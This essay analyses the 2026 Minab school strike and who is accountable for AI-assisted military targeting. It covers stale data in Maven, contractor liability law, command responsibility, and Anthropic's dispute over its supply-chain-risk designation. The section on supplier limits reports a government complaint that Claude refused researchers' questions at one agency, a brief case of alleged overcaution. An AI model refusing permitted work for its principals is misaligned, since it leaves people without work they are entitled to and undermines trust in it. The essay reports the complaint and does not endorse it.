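On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Counts of the dead differ, but *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156, including 120 children. The US had not released its findings when it was published on November 26.

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry to Bloomberg, whose investigation the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 it had its own walls and entrances, and a 2018 satellite image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected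 to the main targeting database, so the site went into Maven, the department's targeting software, as a military facility.

The evidence for different parts of this account varies in strength:

| Claim | Main basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a working school | Satellite images and the school's own website | Established |
| US missiles hit it | A UN fact-finding mission and unnamed US officials | Strong, though the US has not accepted responsibility |
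| The targeting data was years out of date | Unnamed officials, in several news reports | Widely reported, not officially confirmed |
| Some staff relied on Maven to notice stale data | Unnamed officials, in Bloomberg's investigation | Reported |
| AI chose the school by itself | No direct evidence | Not established |

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes the last point, and adds that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, has said people kept the final authority over what to attack. But AI had a large role in preparing the targets. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut much of the work on target lists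 from hours to minutes.

Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

Palantir's position seems to match its contracts. Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of tools like Maven often understand the tools differently from how the contract describes them. If the contract made staff responsible for catching stale data, but staff relied on the software to catch it, nobody was checking for it.

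A proof that Maven processed its records correctly would not have helped, because one of the records was wrong. The department's published accuracy figures would not have helped either, because they measure whether software recognizes objects such as tanks. A better test would have covered the software and the staff together. Testers could have planted 50 outdated records in a practice target list, each contradicted by a recent satellite picture, and counted how many the cell caught. Even if the cell had done poorly, commanders would have known that somebody had to check targets against recent pictures by hand. At an hour for each target, 25 people could have checked 1,000 targets in a working week.

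Safety analysis might have led to the same conclusion. Software like Maven would probably fall into MIL-STD-882E's "influential" category, which assumes that operators don't need the software to avoid an accident. If operators were counting on Maven to flag stale records, that assumption was wrong, and a reviewer could have found this out by interviewing them.

Hegseth had also cut about 90% of the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the site. Officials told Bloomberg that such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and that it is unclear whether a review would have saved the school.

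After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. So the check that some staff had expected was feasible. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". Lewis had briefed the Defense Science Board on the Patriot shootdowns.

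No one has publicly answered for Minab.

### Suing the contractor

*Feres v. United States*, a 1950 Supreme Court decision, generally bars American troops from suing their government for injuries connected with their service. Their families can sue the manufacturer, but it may have a defense.

The leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outward, so water pressure held it shut. The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect under state law if three conditions hold:

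1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that the military has to trade safety against combat effectiveness, and that a jury should not be able to undo that choice by making the contractor pay damages. The contractor would also pass the cost on to the government through higher prices.

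The first condition ties the defense to how the department buys. Suppose the drone's geofence overflows during training at a US base, and the drone flies 65 kilometres and hits a family's car. The strength of the contractor's defense would depend on what the government had approved:

| How the department bought the geofence | Would the defense probably work? |
|---|---|
| Government engineers reviewed the detailed design, including the 32-bit storage, and approved it | Yes, if the contractor did not know of the danger |
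| The contract required only that the drone stay within 10,000 metres | No, since the contractor chose the storage and the product did not conform |
| The department bought a commercial geofence as it stood | Probably not |
| The department approved the contractor's pipeline, which released a new version every week | Doubtful, since nobody in government reviewed that version |

The Court gave an example close to the third row. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number and their hatches happen to open outward, the government has no significant interest in that feature, so the manufacturer gets no protection. A federal appeals court added in *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989) that a "rubber stamp" does not count as approval.

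Looser specifications therefore appear to move legal risk to contractors, even though the reform was meant to make things easier for them. The 2026 act's preference for commercial products also tends to shift risk to them. The position is worse for a contractor supplying a neural network, because a court would have to decide what counts as a "reasonably precise" specification of one. The contractor could ask the department to approve the training photographs and the accuracy required in each condition, and would then have a strong reason to want a detailed assurance case.

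The third condition is a weaker incentive for testing. The Court included it because the defense would otherwise reward contractors for hiding what they knew. But a supplier must pass on only the dangers it knows about, so one that avoids finding out, for example by never fuzzing the geofence, has nothing to report.

The shift in risk is limited in practice because contractors can ask for higher prices or for a promise that the government will cover their losses, and because foreign victims of combat have little chance in American courts. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and some of the families sued the United States and companies that built the ship's Aegis air defense system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court dismissed the case, partly because the law does not impose a duty of care toward the people at whom the military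 directs force in combat. The families at Minab would face the same obstacle.

### False statements

The government can sue a dishonest supplier under the False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, or a false record that supports one, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An insider can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%.

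The False Claims Act covers false statements, so requiring a contractor to certify something gives the government a statement to sue over if it is false. A contractor that certifies false labor costs for the drone's software has made such a statement. Under the 2026 act, nontraditional contractors usually certify no cost data, so the government has no certificate on which to base a case under either the False Claims Act or the 1962 pricing law.

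Lying to the department remains illegal even when the department no longer requires a certificate. If a contractor tells the department that it ran 200 flights under jamming when it ran 20, it has made a false statement, whether or not anyone required the statement. But voluntary claims tend to be vague, and a claim such as "proven in demanding conditions" is hard to disprove.

The recent changes have a mixed effect on security. The September 2026 instruction on software requires evidence, which creates more records that could be false. But in July the department suspended its plan for independent cybersecurity certification, so fewer outsiders will be able to notice a false self-assessment. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* calls the result "a legal minefield for AI contractors".

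Waivers also weaken these cases. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a false statement must be material, meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay. If the government paid in full knowing that a supplier had broken a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An official who regularly accepts software with known flaws, or a board that waives tests, therefore makes it harder to sue later contractors that lie about the same thing.

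The Act does not reach honest ignorance at all. The engineer who reported four correct results from the broken geofence told the truth.

### What a commander could have known

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are responsible for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A commander who orders an unlawful attack is directly responsible for the order. In both cases, responsibility depends largely on what the commander knew about the risk.

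The laws of war also place a duty on the attacking force as a whole, which must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch noted in its response to Minab. A country can breach that duty without any one person being guilty of a crime.

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes its conclusion that the US struck "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission thought the US had relied on intelligence about a senior commander at the site, whereas officials described an old facility left on a list. The difference matters legally because an attacker who acts on a fresh report without checking it has made a decision about that building,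 while one who carries forward an old database entry may never have thought about it.

The White House and State Department rejected the findings, which are not legally binding, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

Test records can show what a commander had been told. Suppose a test report shows that in snow a drone's camera recognizes only 29% of tanks and often mistakes trucks for tanks. A commander who sends the drone to hunt over a snowy town has been warned, and a prosecutor can show the report to a court. If nobody tested the camera in snow, the commander can say that the mistakes were a surprise, and the prosecutor would have to show that any sensible officer would have expected them.

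Kane and Chaudhry see this gap in the Iran war. They argue that no one inside or outside the program can say how many of Maven's identifications were correct, and that when a confident mistake kills people, "no evaluation record exists to establish whether the error was foreseeable". In August they wrote that the department had not set up the testing sandbox, evaluation team and governance body that Congress had ordered, although the deadlines had passed.

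Missing records do not always protect a commander, because using the camera while knowing that nobody had tested it could itself be reckless. But it is much harder to prove that someone ignored an unknown risk than a documented one, particularly when department policy is for commanders to adopt new AI quickly. Missing records can also be unfair to commanders, who may be unable to show that they had good reason to rely on a tool.

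Judging by past practice, criminal charges are unlikely in any case. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 service members but charged none with a crime. It punished no one for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Military law also punishes negligent dereliction of duty, which is easier to prove than a war crime, but a prosecutor would still have to identify a duty that one person neglected. The reported mistakes at Minab were spread among an analyst's notes, an unconnected database, a hurried staff, and a team that had nearly ceased to exist.

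### Whether a supplier may set limits

A supplier can also try to prevent failures by refusing to allow certain military uses of its product. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic's objection to the weapons was partly about assurance, since it argued that current models were not reliable enough to run a weapon with no person involved.

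Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, with a formal determination on March 3, 2026, and barred its products from defense contracts. Anthropic challenged both designations, with different results:

| | California district court, August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defense procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
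| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful, and retaliation for the company's public statements | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

The D.C. Circuit found it reasonable for the government to worry that Anthropic's model, Claude, might prove unreliable at a critical moment, whatever Anthropic's intentions were. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government pointed to Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and to Anthropic's statement that one potential operation would break its terms of use. The department argued that a refusal during combat could cost lives.

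Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version of the model after deployment. The court found that Anthropic having trained the model and being able in theory to send updates was enough. That reasoning would apply to almost any AI supplier.

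Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would discourage companies from building in safeguards. On November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

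The government has a good argument that it should decide how the military uses software. Elected officials, unlike software companies, answer to voters for how the country fights, and soldiers need to know before a mission whether a tool will work. Kane and Chaudhry agree that leaving these decisions to private companies is a problem, but they think the government's claim to be the only judge of proper use is weak while it lacks the staff to check what it buys. The president's June memorandum goes further than the ruling by requiring agencies to end contracts with companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Kane and Chaudhry worry that this favors the suppliers with the fewest restrictions.

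Refusals are also easier to manage than confident errors, because an operator sees a refusal at once and testers can count refusals before a mission. A wrong target that the model presents confidently looks the same as a right one until somebody checks.

When a supplier limits how its product may be used, it makes a technical judgment and claims a veto. The department could require the judgment without granting the veto. Each supplier would declare the conditions in which it has tested its product and the uses it considers unsafe, but it could not block those uses. Under *Boyle*, a supplier that knows of a danger keeps its defense only if it tells the government, but it does not have to forbid the use. If the supplier of the drone's camera declared that it had never tested the network in snow, officials who still wanted to fly the drone in snow would have to run the missing tests or sign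 a statement accepting the risk.
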